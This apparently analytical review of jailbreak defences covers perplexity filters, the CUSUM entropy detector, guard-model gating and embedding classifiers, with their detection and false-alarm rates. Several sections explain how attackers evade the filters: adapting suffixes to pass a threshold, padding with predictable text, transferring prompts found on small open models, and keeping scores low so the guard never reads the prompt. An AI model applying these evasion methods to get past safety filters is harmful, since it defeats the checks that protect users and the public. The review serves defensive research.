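Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, replaced the language model with a table of token pairs. They counted how often each token follows each other token in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and scientific papers. The probability of a token given the one before it is then

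P(b | a) = count(a, b) / count(a)

with one added to each pair's count so that an unseen pair does not get a probability of zero. The filter computes perplexity from these probabilities over every run of eight tokens, and flags the prompt if any run scores 38,276 or more. Boreiko and colleagues chose that threshold so that 99.9% of runs from natural text would pass. It is very lenient. Guessing at random among the 32,000 tokens of the vocabulary would give a perplexity of 32,000, so a run has to look less likely than random guessing before the filter flags it.

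Even this filter cut the success of the two strongest optimized attacks to effectively zero, as long as nobody had adapted them to it. It had little effect on attacks designed to produce fluent text, which were much weaker to begin with. The next section covers what happened when Boreiko and colleagues adapted the strong attacks to the filter.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports Google's tests of a perplexity filter on instructions planted in emails. Google used harmless emails to set thresholds that would flag very few of them. On attacks from one search method that produces gibberish, the filter caught 75% of those on Gemini 1.5 Flash with no false alarms, and 68% of those on Gemini 1.5 Pro with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It caught 90% of attacks that Google had made on a smaller open model and transferred to Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a false-alarm rate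 of about 0.6%. In a separate comparison of window sizes, 20-token windows worked best, catching 81% of attacks with no false alarms and about 90% with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

These detection rates are lower than the near-perfect ones from 2023. One likely reason is the choice of threshold, since Jain and colleagues' filters flagged ordinary instructions much more often. The attacks and models also differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that near-perfect detection of gibberish came with more false alarms.

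Google also used two attack methods in which a language model writes the planted instruction in plain English. With the perplexity filter set to a 1% false-alarm rate, the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time against Gemini 2.0. Google had developed this attack against a model with no defenses, so it wasn't designed to evade the filter. It got past because text written by a language model is already fluent.

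### An audit on semantic jailbreaks

Pratap and colleagues report the worst failure in their 2026 audit, where a perplexity filter never fired in 3,000 records of semantic jailbreaks. The finding is probably right, but the figure of 3,000 makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

The 3,000 records come from 100 prompts, each paired with six models and five thresholds. A prompt that stays below the lowest threshold also stays below the other four, so those four add no information. The choice of model also adds little if one reference model computes the score, because the score is then the same whichever model will answer the prompt. That leaves 100 prompts that did not exceed one threshold. If none of 100 independent prompts is detected, one can be 95% confident that the true detection rate is below 3%, compared with 0.1% for 3,000 independent prompts.

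The audit also tested a related but different filter from the one in the 2023 study. Pratap and colleagues used what they call a token-ratio detector, with a sliding window of 10 tokens, while Alon and Kamfonas had used perplexity over the whole prompt, either alone or combined with prompt length.

The records also list 803 prompts, or 27%, as "filtered" by the token-ratio heuristic, although none of their scores was above the threshold. If the heuristic blocked those prompts, then "never fired" describes only part of the defense. The attack success rates don't show whether it did. The average was 13.33% without the filter and 11.53% with it, and a filter that never fires cannot cause that drop. But while the rate fell from 24% to 11% on Phi-4, it rose from 0% to 5% on Gemma 4, and blocking prompts cannot cause a rise. Random variation between runs may explain much of these changes, in which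 case small differences elsewhere in the audit also deserve little weight.

The audit did not include gibberish attacks, which would have shown that this version of the filter could detect something. It also did not run harmless prompts through the filter, so it cannot establish Pratap and colleagues' conclusion that the jailbreaks scored below the average harmless prompt and that no threshold could therefore separate them.

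The better reason to believe the main finding is that it agrees with other evidence. Alon and Kamfonas's classifier missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks, the LessWrong post reproduced the low scores of that collection almost exactly, and Google's fluent attacks passed a filter that caught most of the gibberish. Pratap and colleagues call the result a deployment failure rather than a design failure, because Alon and Kamfonas had said from the start that their method did not work on human-written jailbreaks. NVIDIA, however, tells developers in its documentation that jailbreak attempts typically have higher perplexity, which is true of adversarial suffixes but not of jailbreaks in general.

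### False alarms on ordinary instructions

Jain and colleagues ran their filters on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions used to test chatbots. The table shows the share of these harmless prompts that each filter flagged.

| Model computing the perplexity | Whole-prompt filter | Windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.06% | 14.78% |
| Falcon-Instruct | 2.73% | 3.85% |
| Guanaco | 5.71% | 16.15% |
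| ChatGLM | 4.35% | 2.48% |
| MPT-Chat | 7.58% | 7.08% |
| Average | 6.29% | 8.87% |

The windowed filter's rates vary about sixfold, even though the instructions and the rule for setting the threshold are the same. A company that switched to a different model for computing perplexity would have to measure its false alarm rate again.

Many of the false alarms probably come from how Jain and colleagues set the threshold. They used the highest score among the AdvBench requests, but these are all short, direct commands in standard English, so they are a poor guide to how high an ordinary user's prompt might score. A threshold based on AlpacaEval would have raised fewer false alarms, though it might have let more attacks through.

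Jain and colleagues concluded that rejecting about one in ten harmless prompts would be "untenable." They thought the filter was more promising as a way to select prompts for other defenses, or as one signal in a wider effort to find malicious users. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* applies a stricter standard and calls even a 1% false-alarm rate high.

Boreiko and colleagues came much closer to a usable rate. They tested their token-pair filter on 27,630 harmless instructions that were not in the text used to build it, and 99.9% passed. But they left out instructions shorter than 16 tokens, and the instructions in the full collection average only about 30 tokens. Longer prompts give a windowed filter more chances to make a mistake. A 1,000-token document contains 125 separate eight-token runs. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of being flagged,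 the filter would flag about 12% of such documents. Real runs are not independent, because odd text tends to come in clusters, so the true figure could be quite different, and a company whose users paste in long documents would need to measure it.

### Other languages

Boreiko and colleagues also translated 300 plain harmful requests, without suffixes, from the benchmark HarmBench into 12 languages. Since the filter measures only how common the token pairs are, its rejections give a rough idea of how it would treat harmless prompts in the same languages.

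| Language | Rejected | Language | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 68.7% | Turkish | 17.3% |
| Hungarian | 60.3% | Russian | 1.0% |
| Polish | 52.3% | English (original) | 0.3% |
| Czech | 51.7% | Japanese | 0.3% |
| French | 37.7% | Korean | 0.0% |
| German | 29.0% | Chinese | 0.0% |
| Spanish | 26.3% | | |

The filter rejected one of 300 requests in English and 206 of the same 300 in Finnish. Boreiko and colleagues describe the rejection rates as relatively low for most languages with simple word forms, but the filter rejected more than a quarter of the prompts in both German and Spanish, which is a high rate for people who use those languages.

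They attribute this to the filter's training text, which is officially English-only, and to its tokenizer, which was designed mainly for English. Finnish and Hungarian add many endings to words, and the tokenizer splits these words into fragments that rarely occur next to each other in English text.

Russian also has many word endings, yet the filter rejected only 1% of the Russian requests, so word structure can't be the whole explanation. The script probably matters. An English-centered tokenizer tends to break Cyrillic, Chinese and Korean text into very small pieces, sometimes single bytes, and pairs of these pieces recur very often. If this is the reason, the low rejection rates don't show that the filter works in these languages, because it might also pass gibberish written in their scripts.

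A small group of users can produce most of the false alarms. Suppose a service receives a million harmless prompts a day, of which 1% are in Finnish. At the rates in the table, the filter would reject about 6,870 of the 10,000 Finnish prompts. If it rejected 0.1% of the other 990,000, that would add only about 990. The overall false-alarm rate of 0.8% would look tolerable, but the service would be close to useless in Finnish.

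A company could build a separate filter, or at least set a separate threshold, for each language. It would first have to identify the prompt's language, which is hard when the prompt mixes languages or is only a few words long.

### Code, mathematics and very short prompts

Programmers face a similar problem to the Finnish speakers, because harmless code and mathematical notation can also have high perplexity. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* warns that there may be no single threshold and window size that suits every topic. A threshold that works for emails could be too strict for a coding assistant, but loosening it to allow code could let gibberish through in emails.

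Alon and Kamfonas's results are more encouraging on this point. Their harmless prompts included 10,000 Python instructions and nearly 25,000 problems from a dataset for teaching models logical reasoning, yet their two-feature classifier raised only about one false alarm in the whole test. Including length as a feature seems to have helped, because it let the classifier accept high perplexity in short prompts. But programming exercises are tidier than what programmers paste into a chatbot, and Alon and Kamfonas said their study was limited by a lack of data reflecting the full range of real use.

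Perplexity filters are unreliable on very short prompts because perplexity is averaged over tokens. A rare name hardly changes the average in a 200-token prompt but can largely determine it in a three-token one. A prompt containing only a misspelled word or a product code can easily score higher than a real attack.

A prompt that is only one token long has no perplexity score, because the model has no earlier token from which to predict it. Alon and Kamfonas found 33 such messages in their conversations with GPT-4, including "yes," "continue," "thanks" and "389." A filter needs a separate rule for these prompts, and the obvious rule is to let them pass.

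Most of these messages make sense as replies, such as "continue" after a model has stopped halfway through an answer. A filter could take the conversation so far into account when it scores each message, which would give "continue" a low perplexity. But it would have to average over only the new message, or a long, ordinary conversation could hide a suffix in the same way as a long request.

### What a flag is worth when attacks are rare

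If a share π of all prompts are attacks, and a filter has detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, the share of flags that are correct is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day and 1,000 of them are attacks. The table compares Jain and colleagues' windowed filter, at its average false-alarm rate, with a filter whose false-alarm rate is 0.1%, assuming both catch every attack.

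| | False-alarm rate of 8.87% | False-alarm rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | about 88,600 | about 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 1.1% | 50% |

At the higher rate, a person who sends 20 harmless prompts a day would be blocked almost twice a day, compared with once every 50 days at the lower rate. If reviewers spent 30 seconds on each flag, the first filter would need more than 90 people working eight-hour days, while the second would need two or three.

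Test sets can hide this problem because many contain about as many attacks as harmless prompts. If half the prompts in a test set were attacks, a filter that caught every attack and had a false-alarm rate of 8.87% would be correct in 92% of its flags. In real traffic, attacks would have to make up about 8% of all prompts for half of the same filter's flags to be correct.

Assuming perfect detection is also too generous. In Google's comparison of window sizes, the best filter caught 81% of gibberish attacks at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If every attack on the imaginary service were gibberish, 45% of the filter's flags would be correct. If half the attacks were fluent and the filter missed all of those, it would catch 405 attacks a day and let 595 through, and 29% of its flags would be correct.

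Filters that read meaning also raise false alarms, but on different prompts. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) found that words such as "bomb" or "Nazi party" can trigger them in harmless historical or medical discussions. A perplexity filter is unlikely to flag a historian's prompts, but it may flag those of a programmer or a Finnish speaker. The paper concluded that once a filter catches most known attacks, developers should focus on reducing false alarms.

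A company could send flagged prompts to a slower check that reads them for meaning, as Jain and colleagues suggest, instead of blocking them all. In the example with the higher false-alarm rate, this second check would handle about 90,000 prompts a day instead of a million. If it wrongly rejected 1% of the harmless ones, the company would block about 890 of them a day instead of 88,600.

Checking perplexity first does save money. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* offers perplexity checks, computed with a larger version of GPT-2, as a faster and less expensive alternative to asking a language model whether each prompt is safe. But if only flagged prompts go on to the second check, a fluent jailbreak never reaches it. To catch fluent jailbreaks, the company would have to run the slower check on the other 910,000 prompts as well.

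## Perplexity filters tested on attackers who write fluently

Attackers who know about a perplexity filter can search for attack prompts that also pass it. This leaves them fewer prompts to use, so their attacks may succeed less often, take more computing time, or both. The filter protects a model from these attackers only to the extent that it has these effects. Researchers have measured them several times since 2023, and the effects now look much smaller than they first did.

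### Early attempts to lower perplexity

In 2023, Jain and colleagues ran a search that scored each candidate suffix on both how likely the model was to comply and how low the suffix's perplexity was. They kept the computing budget of the original suffix attack and tested the suffixes on 100 harmful requests. As they gave perplexity more weight, the success rate fell until requests with a suffix did worse than requests without one.

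Just before the attack stopped working, nearly all of the prompts passed a whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed a windowed one. Shortening the suffix helped. At the best length tested, the attack succeeded 52% of the time and passed the windowed filter 32% of the time. An attack must do both to work against a filtered model, so at most 32% could have worked. If success and passing the filter were independent, the figure would be about 17%.

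Jain and colleagues attribute this to the search method, because swapping a token to lower perplexity often ruins the attack. They left open whether better search methods would solve the problem. Later methods have at least made suffixes shorter. Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, report success on all 40 open models they tested, with suffixes averaging just over seven tokens. A suffix that short doesn't fill a ten-token window, so the ordinary words around it lower the window's perplexity.

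In 2024, Kim and colleagues got past a perplexity filter most of the time by padding their attacks with predictable text. This took almost no extra effort and didn't require a better search for attack suffixes. But the suffix was still gibberish, so a filter that scores text one window at a time could still have caught it. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) reports a similar failure for documents that a model retrieves while working, where one simple change made planted text score as more fluent than legitimate text.

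After these two results, whole-prompt filters were known to be easy to beat, but nobody had shown a strong attack that could get through a windowed filter.

### Strong attacks against a windowed filter

Boreiko and colleagues showed one in 2025. Their filter uses the table of token pairs from the previous section and the same lenient threshold, which accepts 99.9% of eight-token runs from real text.

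The paper calls this acceptance rate the true positive rate (TPR) because it treats natural text as the positive class. Most work on detectors uses TPR for the share of attacks caught. Here, a TPR of 99.9% means that the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of natural text, and it doesn't measure how many attacks the filter catches.

They ran five kinds of attack on ten open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, using 300 harmful requests from HarmBench. Every model also had a system prompt (fixed instructions that a company places before the user's message) that told it to answer safely. For the adaptive tests, they changed each attack to keep only candidates that passed the filter.

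The strongest attack succeeded on 89% of requests without a filter. With the filter, it succeeded on none before it was adapted and on 82% afterward.

| Model | No filter | Filter, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 82% | 63% |
| Llama 2 13B | 96% | 91% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 96% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 95% | 81% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 94% | 91% |
| Gemma 7B | 46% | 45% |
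| Gemma 2 2B | 94% | 91% |
| Starling 7B | 96% | 96% |
| Vicuna 13B | 98% | 95% |
| Average | 89% | 82% |

The filter clearly lowered the attacks' success rate on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 1B. On six of the other models, it lowered the rate by three percentage points or less. Differences that small mean little, because the verdicts of the model used to judge whether an attack had succeeded differed from those of human graders on about 8% of answers. Gemma 7B resisted the attacks best, with or without the filter. It often began to comply and then refused.

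This filter would have seemed nearly perfect if it had been tested only on unadapted attacks. Boreiko and colleagues also blame weak tests for the gap between their results and the encouraging ones from 2023. They argue that the earlier adaptive attacks had low success rates even on models with little safety training, and so created a false sense of security.

### The adapted attacks were still gibberish

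The adapted suffixes weren't fluent, so the table doesn't show that attackers can write fluently with almost no drawback. In the example that Boreiko and colleagues print, the original suffix mixes several alphabets with scraps of code, and the adapted one is mostly common English words in a nonsensical order.

In their measurements of attacks on Llama 2 7B, adaptation lowered the median perplexity under the token-pair model from about 12 million to 36,045. The search had stopped just under the filter's threshold of 38,276, which is still above the perplexity that random guessing would give. When measured with Llama 2 itself, which predicts text better, the median fell from about 784,000 to 56,000, still far above that of ordinary prose.

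The filter ruled out only the strangest token pairs, so attackers could still use other nonsense and didn't have to write naturally. This follows from the low false-alarm rate, because a threshold that accepts nearly everything people write, including code and typing errors, also accepts a lot of text that nobody would write.

The attack on Llama 3.1 8B hardly needed adapting to the filter. Even without one, its token pairs were more common than those in the attack on Llama 2 7B, and adding the filter lowered the attack's success rate by only one point. Boreiko and colleagues suggest that the newer model's developers may have trained it on gibberish attacks, leaving only more natural ones to find. If so, that training already stops some of the attacks the filter would catch. The large drops on Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 1B show that the filter still helps with some newer models.

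The other attacks better show how much real fluency lowered success rates at the time. Three of the five methods were designed to produce readable text from the start. Without any filter, they succeeded on average on 22%, 13% and 10% of requests, compared with 89% for the strongest gibberish attack. Adapting the three to the filter changed their rates by at most three percentage points. But the methods also differed in other ways, such as how they searched and how much computing they used, so fluency can't account for the whole gap.

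How much success attackers lose by writing fluently also depends on how well they write. One of the three methods used Mixtral, an open model from 2023, to rewrite requests. In the Google tests covered earlier, the best instructions written by a language model nearly always succeeded despite a perplexity filter. Those instructions were planted in emails and did not request dangerous information, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that the low success rates of fluent attacks around 2024 reflected weak attackers more than any lasting disadvantage of fluent writing.

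### A stricter threshold

A company could lower the perplexity threshold until the filter blocks the nonsense. Boreiko and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 7B with the first 50 of their requests. When the filter accepted only 95% of real text, the adapted attack succeeded on at most about 25% of requests, down from roughly 62% at the lenient threshold.

That is a large improvement, but the 5% false-alarm rate is fifty times the original and applies to each run of eight tokens. If we treat the runs as independent, as in the previous section's rough calculation, 99.8% of 1,000-token documents would trigger a false alarm. The real share would be lower, but probably still too high for a service where people paste in reports or contracts.

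The 25% also comes from one of the most resistant models in the study. Boreiko and colleagues took the prompts they had found for Llama 2 7B at each threshold and tried them on six larger models, including GPT-4o. The success rate stayed high on most of these, however strict the threshold, and was lowest on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Boreiko and colleagues conclude that a perplexity filter run by the provider could make models much safer with little downside for users. Their transfer results are evidence against this, because prompts that passed a strict filter and mostly failed on the small model still worked on many of the large ones.

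### Whether extra computing counts as protection

Filters can also slow an attacker's search for a successful attack. Boreiko and colleagues compared their token-pair filter with one that uses Llama 2 7B's own perplexity, as Jain and colleagues had. They set both filters to accept 99.9% of real text and adapted the strongest attack to each, using the same 50 requests.

| Filter | Attack success rate | Median operations per attack | Relative cost |
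|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 1 |
| Token pairs, windowed | 62% | 5.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 1.5 |
| Model's own perplexity, windowed | 62% | 2.3 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 6.8 |

Every prompt that passed the windowed filter based on the model's own perplexity also passed a whole-prompt version. Attacking a filter based on Llama 2's perplexity takes more computing than attacking one based on token pairs, because the attacker has to run Llama 2 on every candidate prompt, while looking up token pairs takes almost no time. Boreiko and colleagues also cut the slower search short to save computing, so 62% may understate what an attacker who searched longer could achieve.

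Jain and colleagues argue that a defense can help by making attacks take more computing. Searching for a suffix already took 100,000 to a million times as much computing as attacking an image classifier, and real attackers have limited budgets. They mention a defense for image classifiers that nobody had broken, although other researchers suspected that attacking it just took too much computing.

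Boreiko and colleagues call this kind of protection a false sense of robustness, partly because it makes defenses hard to test. If an attack takes more resources than researchers have, they may report that a defense works when they have only failed to test it properly. Boreiko and colleagues prefer a filter that takes few resources to attack, because a low attack success rate is then better evidence that the defense works.

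On these numbers, they have the better case. A processor that sustained 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, a plausible rate for one data-center chip, would need about a minute and a half per attack without a filter and about ten minutes with the filter that requires more computation. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon can wait that long. The argument from added computation would be much stronger if the filter turned minutes into years.

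An attacker may also need to run the search only once. As Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge when discussing how they count operations, a successful prompt can be posted online, and anyone can then use it without doing any computation. The transfer results make this worse for companies, because an attacker can run the search privately on a small open model.

The extra work of evading the filter could matter more if the attacker couldn't calculate its score. All of these tests gave the attacker full knowledge of the filter. An outsider attacking a commercial service might learn about its filter only by having prompts rejected, and the company could log each rejection and close the account. But that benefit would come from secrecy and monitoring, and any other filter with a hidden score would provide it equally.

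The perplexity filters lowered the attack success rate on Llama 2 7B from 90% to 62%. The token-pair filter did this while raising the attacker's computing by only half, so the sevenfold increase did not lower the rate further.

### Adding up uncertainty instead of averaging it

If an attack spreads its oddness over many tokens, no short window looks alarming. Mohammed Alshaalan and Miguel Rodrigues of University College London designed a detector for this case in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, which they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. It looks for a lasting shift in entropy rather than one very strange stretch.

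The detector measures entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token before processing it. Alshaalan and Rodrigues give an intuitive reason why attacks should raise entropy. A search that has to keep its text fluent can choose only tokens that are plausible under the model, and it has more of these to choose from where the model is uncertain.

What counts as normal uncertainty comes from the system prompt, which stays the same for every user. Let μ be the median entropy over the system prompt, and σ a measure of how far its entropies typically lie from that median. The excess uncertainty at token t of the user's message is

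Z<sub>t</sub> = (H<sub>t</sub> − μ) / σ

where H<sub>t</sub> is the entropy at that token. The detector then keeps a running sum that never goes below zero:

W<sub>t</sub> = max(0, W<sub>t−1</sub> + Z<sub>t</sub>)

It raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold. The method, called CUSUM (for cumulative sum), comes from a 1954 paper by E. S. Page on continuous inspection.

This invented example uses a threshold of 5. In the first prompt, an adversarial suffix begins at token 5. The second prompt is harmless but contains one surprising name at token 3.

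| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack: excess | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.6 | −0.9 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Attack: running sum | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 4.7 | **5.7** |
| Harmless: excess | 0.2 | −0.4 | 3.0 | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −0.9 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Harmless: running sum | 0.2 | 0 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |

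No token in the attack has an excess above 1.2, so a filter that looked only for the highest value would flag the harmless prompt first. The running sum flags the attack instead, because the sum falls back within a few tokens of the harmless spike, while the small excesses in the suffix add up and pass the threshold at token 10. The sum was last at zero at token 4, so the detector can also report that the suffix probably began at token 5.

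### A test that takes perplexity away

Alshaalan and Rodrigues designed their test so that ordinary perplexity would be useless. They collected 1,012 attacks from five search methods, most of which try to keep their text fluent. They then chose 1,012 harmless prompts with the same distribution of perplexity as the fluent attacks, taking half from a set of questions in many languages and half from a set of varied instructions. They repeated the test on six open models, and the table gives each detector's AUROC.

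| Model | Whole-prompt perplexity | Best windowed perplexity | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

Whole-prompt perplexity did no better than guessing, as the design ensured. Windowed perplexity did much better, because attacks tend to have a few less predictable stretches even when the averages match. The running sum clearly beat the best window on three models, differed little or not at all on Vicuna 13B and Qwen2.5 7B, and did worse on Vicuna 7B. The comparison slightly favors the windows, because the table shows the best of five window sizes for each model.

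An AUROC of 0.88 still allows many false alarms. Based on the other scores that Alshaalan and Rodrigues report for Llama 2 7B, the running sum caught about 84% of the attacks and flagged about 22% of the harmless prompts, while the best windowed filter caught about 83% and flagged about 42%. The running sum therefore roughly halved the false alarms, a substantial gain. But no company could block one in five harmless prompts, even if everyday traffic would be easier than this test.

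The gap between the methods widened when the harmless prompts were chosen to have about three times the perplexity of the attacks. The running sum's average AUROC over the six models rose from 0.87 to 0.88, while the windowed filter's fell from 0.83 to 0.80. Text that is consistently hard to predict, such as a technical manual, is less likely to cause a false alarm with the running sum than with the windowed filter. Alshaalan and Rodrigues reset the thresholds for each version of the test, so the result doesn't show how well a fixed threshold would work if a company's traffic changed.

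Unlike a windowed perplexity filter, the detector adds up values over time and uses the model's uncertainty instead of how surprising the actual token was. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested all four combinations of these features and their alternatives on Llama 2 7B to see which difference mattered.

| AUROC | Surprise | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Running sum | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Highest single token | 0.78 | 0.71 |

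The running sum accounts for the improvement. Switching from surprise to uncertainty made the result worse in both rows, so the detector they recommend isn't the best one in their experiment. They kept uncertainty because it lets them take the normal level from the system prompt. Perplexity averages the surprise of individual tokens. At least on this model, that surprise still carried a good deal of information about fluent attacks, and much of it was lost in the averaging.

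### Attacks the detector hasn't met

None of the attacks in this test was adapted to the running sum. Some had been optimized to get past a different defense, Meta's guard model Llama Guard. The fluent methods tried to keep perplexity low, so they were adapted to older filters at most. Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge that attackers may try to design suffixes that cause smaller shifts in entropy.

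The detector's scores should therefore be compared with the 0% that the token-pair filter allowed before anyone adapted an attack to it, rather than the 82% it allowed afterwards. An attacker with access to the model can compute the running sum as easily as the perplexity, and could reject candidates that score too high. It is not known whether enough good candidates would remain. The constraint might be harder to satisfy than the token-pair filter's, because small excesses also count against the attacker, but in 2023 researchers also expected windowed perplexity to be hard to satisfy.

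In an additional experiment that comes closer to the problem, Alshaalan and Rodrigues left out one search method at a time, set the threshold using the others, and tested the detector on the one they had left out. They report F1, a score that weights missed attacks and false alarms equally. On the full test, the running sum had scored between 0.77 and 0.85, ahead of the best windowed filter on every model, though only barely on one. On the left-out methods, its average was between 0.45 and 0.49, and the windowed filter was ahead by 0.01 or 0.02.

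Most of that fall comes from the mix of prompts in these tests. Each has only 100 to 312 attacks against the 1,012 harmless prompts, so false alarms lower F1 more. With 200 attacks, the detection and false-alarm rates worked out above for Llama 2 7B would give an F1 of only about 0.57. The running sum's loss of its lead over windowed perplexity is more worrying, because both detectors faced the same imbalance. Part of the running sum's advantage seems to come from having its threshold set on the kinds of attack it will face, and an adaptive attacker would use other kinds.

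A running sum also works only if the individual scores are high enough to add up. Pratap and colleagues used CUSUM on conversations in which a user spreads a harmful goal over four messages. They added up how harmful each message looked, not how uncertain the model was about each token. The monitor flagged 12% of the 2,526 conversations in which the model gave in and 15% of the 3,474 in which it didn't, so its alarms didn't help distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. The researchers count alarms on failed attacks as false alarms, though a failed attack may still be worth flagging. The individual messages looked polite and harmless, so their scores weren't consistently high enough to build up. The monitor performed this poorly even though the attackers didn't know about it.

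The entropy detector may have the same trouble with a semantic jailbreak that has no suffix. If a whole prompt is one consistent story, the model's uncertainty may never shift and stay high. Alshaalan and Rodrigues limit their claims to suffixes that a search has added to a user's request.

### Deciding when to call a guard model

With false-alarm rates like these, the detector is better suited to choosing which prompts to check further. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested it as a gate that sends prompts with a low running sum straight to the main model and the rest to Llama Guard. The gate reuses calculations that the main model makes anyway, while Llama Guard took about half a second per prompt on a high-end processor.

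The test used 17,297 prompts, of which 724 (4.2%) were attacks. The harmless prompts again had unusually high perplexity. At the threshold with the best F1, the gate avoided 22% of calls to the first version of Llama Guard and 17% of calls to the second. Accepting any threshold whose F1 matched the best to two decimal places raised those figures to 42% and 34%. Under the same looser rule, a gate based on windowed perplexity avoided 18% and 14% of calls.

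Alshaalan and Rodrigues write in their conference summary that the gate cuts costs "without weakening protection." That is true of F1, but with the largest savings, the share of attacks caught by the first version of Llama Guard fell from 85% to 82%, so about 20 more of the 724 attacks got through. F1 held steady because the gate also kept some harmless prompts away from the guard, which would have wrongly flagged them. In return for the missed attacks, the company would save about 7,300 calls, or a little over an hour of processor time.

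That tradeoff might be sensible for a service where a successful attack does little damage, but not for one where a single answer could help someone make a weapon. Every attack in the stream had an optimized suffix, so the comparison also leaves out semantic jailbreaks, which the gate might never send to the guard.

The gate also gives an adaptive attacker a second option. Instead of having to get past Llama Guard, the attacker can keep the running sum low so that Llama Guard never reads the prompt, and can choose whichever is easier. A company could limit the damage by also sending Llama Guard a random sample of the prompts that the gate lets through, which would at least show how many attacks the gate was missing.

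## Filters that read meaning in language models: controlled tests

Filters that read meaning stop many published jailbreaks that pass a perplexity filter. They do much worse on kinds of prompts that weren't in their training data, and an attacker who can see a small detector's score can usually get past it.

### How these filters reach a decision

Galinkin and Sablotny (2024), in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, tested an embedding-distance check that stores known harmless prompts as well as known jailbreaks. It finds the k stored prompts with the highest cosine similarity to the new one and averages their labels:

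score = (1/k) Σ y<sub>i</sub>, where y<sub>i</sub> is +1 for a jailbreak and −1 for a harmless prompt

If seven of the ten nearest prompts are jailbreaks, the score is 0.4, and a filter with a threshold of 0 flags the new prompt. A company only has to store one more embedding to cover a newly discovered jailbreak.

A classifier trained on embeddings learns a rule from the labeled examples instead of looking them up. The simplest kind computes

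p(attack) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where h is the prompt's embedding, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The classifier can give little weight to the parts of the embedding that mostly reflect subject matter. But it has to work with the embedding it gets, and the model that produced h may have blurred the difference between an attack and a harmless prompt.

A small fine-tuned detector can use the same formula as its last step, but its training also changes the model that produces h. Most of these detectors start from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, or one of its successors. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 has a version with 86 million parameters, about a hundredth the size of a typical guard model, so a company can afford to run it on every prompt.

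Guard models have billions of parameters, and some work from a written policy. Meta's Llama Guard reads a list of hazard categories along with the conversation, then labels the conversation "safe" or "unsafe" and names the category. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads a policy written by the company using it and reasons about how the policy applies before giving a verdict. That company can change what it blocks by editing the policy, without training a new model.

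The wording of a filter's instructions can greatly affect its accuracy. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tried four wordings of a request to an ordinary chat model, Llama 3.1 8B, to spot instructions planted in documents and emails. The detection rate ranged from 11% to 93%, and the false-alarm rate from 1.4% to 18.9%. With the wording that gave 93% detection, the model also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one collection. A model trained as a guard may be less sensitive to wording, but a company that writes its own policy should test each version on harmless prompts as well as attacks.

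### Embeddings tested on familiar jailbreaks

Galinkin and Sablotny of NVIDIA compared these methods on about 17,000 prompts, including 1,580 jailbreaks, and kept a fifth of the prompts for testing. The distance check caught 88% of the jailbreaks with a false-alarm rate of 3.1%. A small neural network trained on the same embeddings caught 87% with a false-alarm rate of 2.4%, which is only slightly better overall. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, used different embeddings and caught only 78%, but flagged just 0.9% of the harmless prompts.

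The random forest then caught 96% of the jailbreaks in a collection called JailbreakHub, which Galinkin and Sablotny considered their most realistic test. It caught only 19% of those in ToxicChat, a collection of real requests to a chatbot. Most of the jailbreaks used in training came from the same source as JailbreakHub, so the ToxicChat result is the better guide to how the filter would handle new attacks.

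Embeddings have trouble with jailbreaks partly because a disguised request resembles both a harmful prompt and a harmless one. *Defending against Jailbreak through Early Exit Generation of Large Language Models* (2024) compares 60 harmless prompts, 60 plainly harmful ones and a set of jailbreaks. In the model's final layer, the jailbreaks lay between the other two groups. They were closer to the harmful prompts in an early layer, which suggests taking the embedding from that layer. But when Fomin tried different layers on a much larger collection, none was best for every kind of attack.

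Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, measured how much fine-tuning helps. They left out gibberish attacks and trained each classifier 30 times on different random splits of the data.

| Method | Jailbreaks caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed BERT embeddings, best classifier | 81% | 0.912 |
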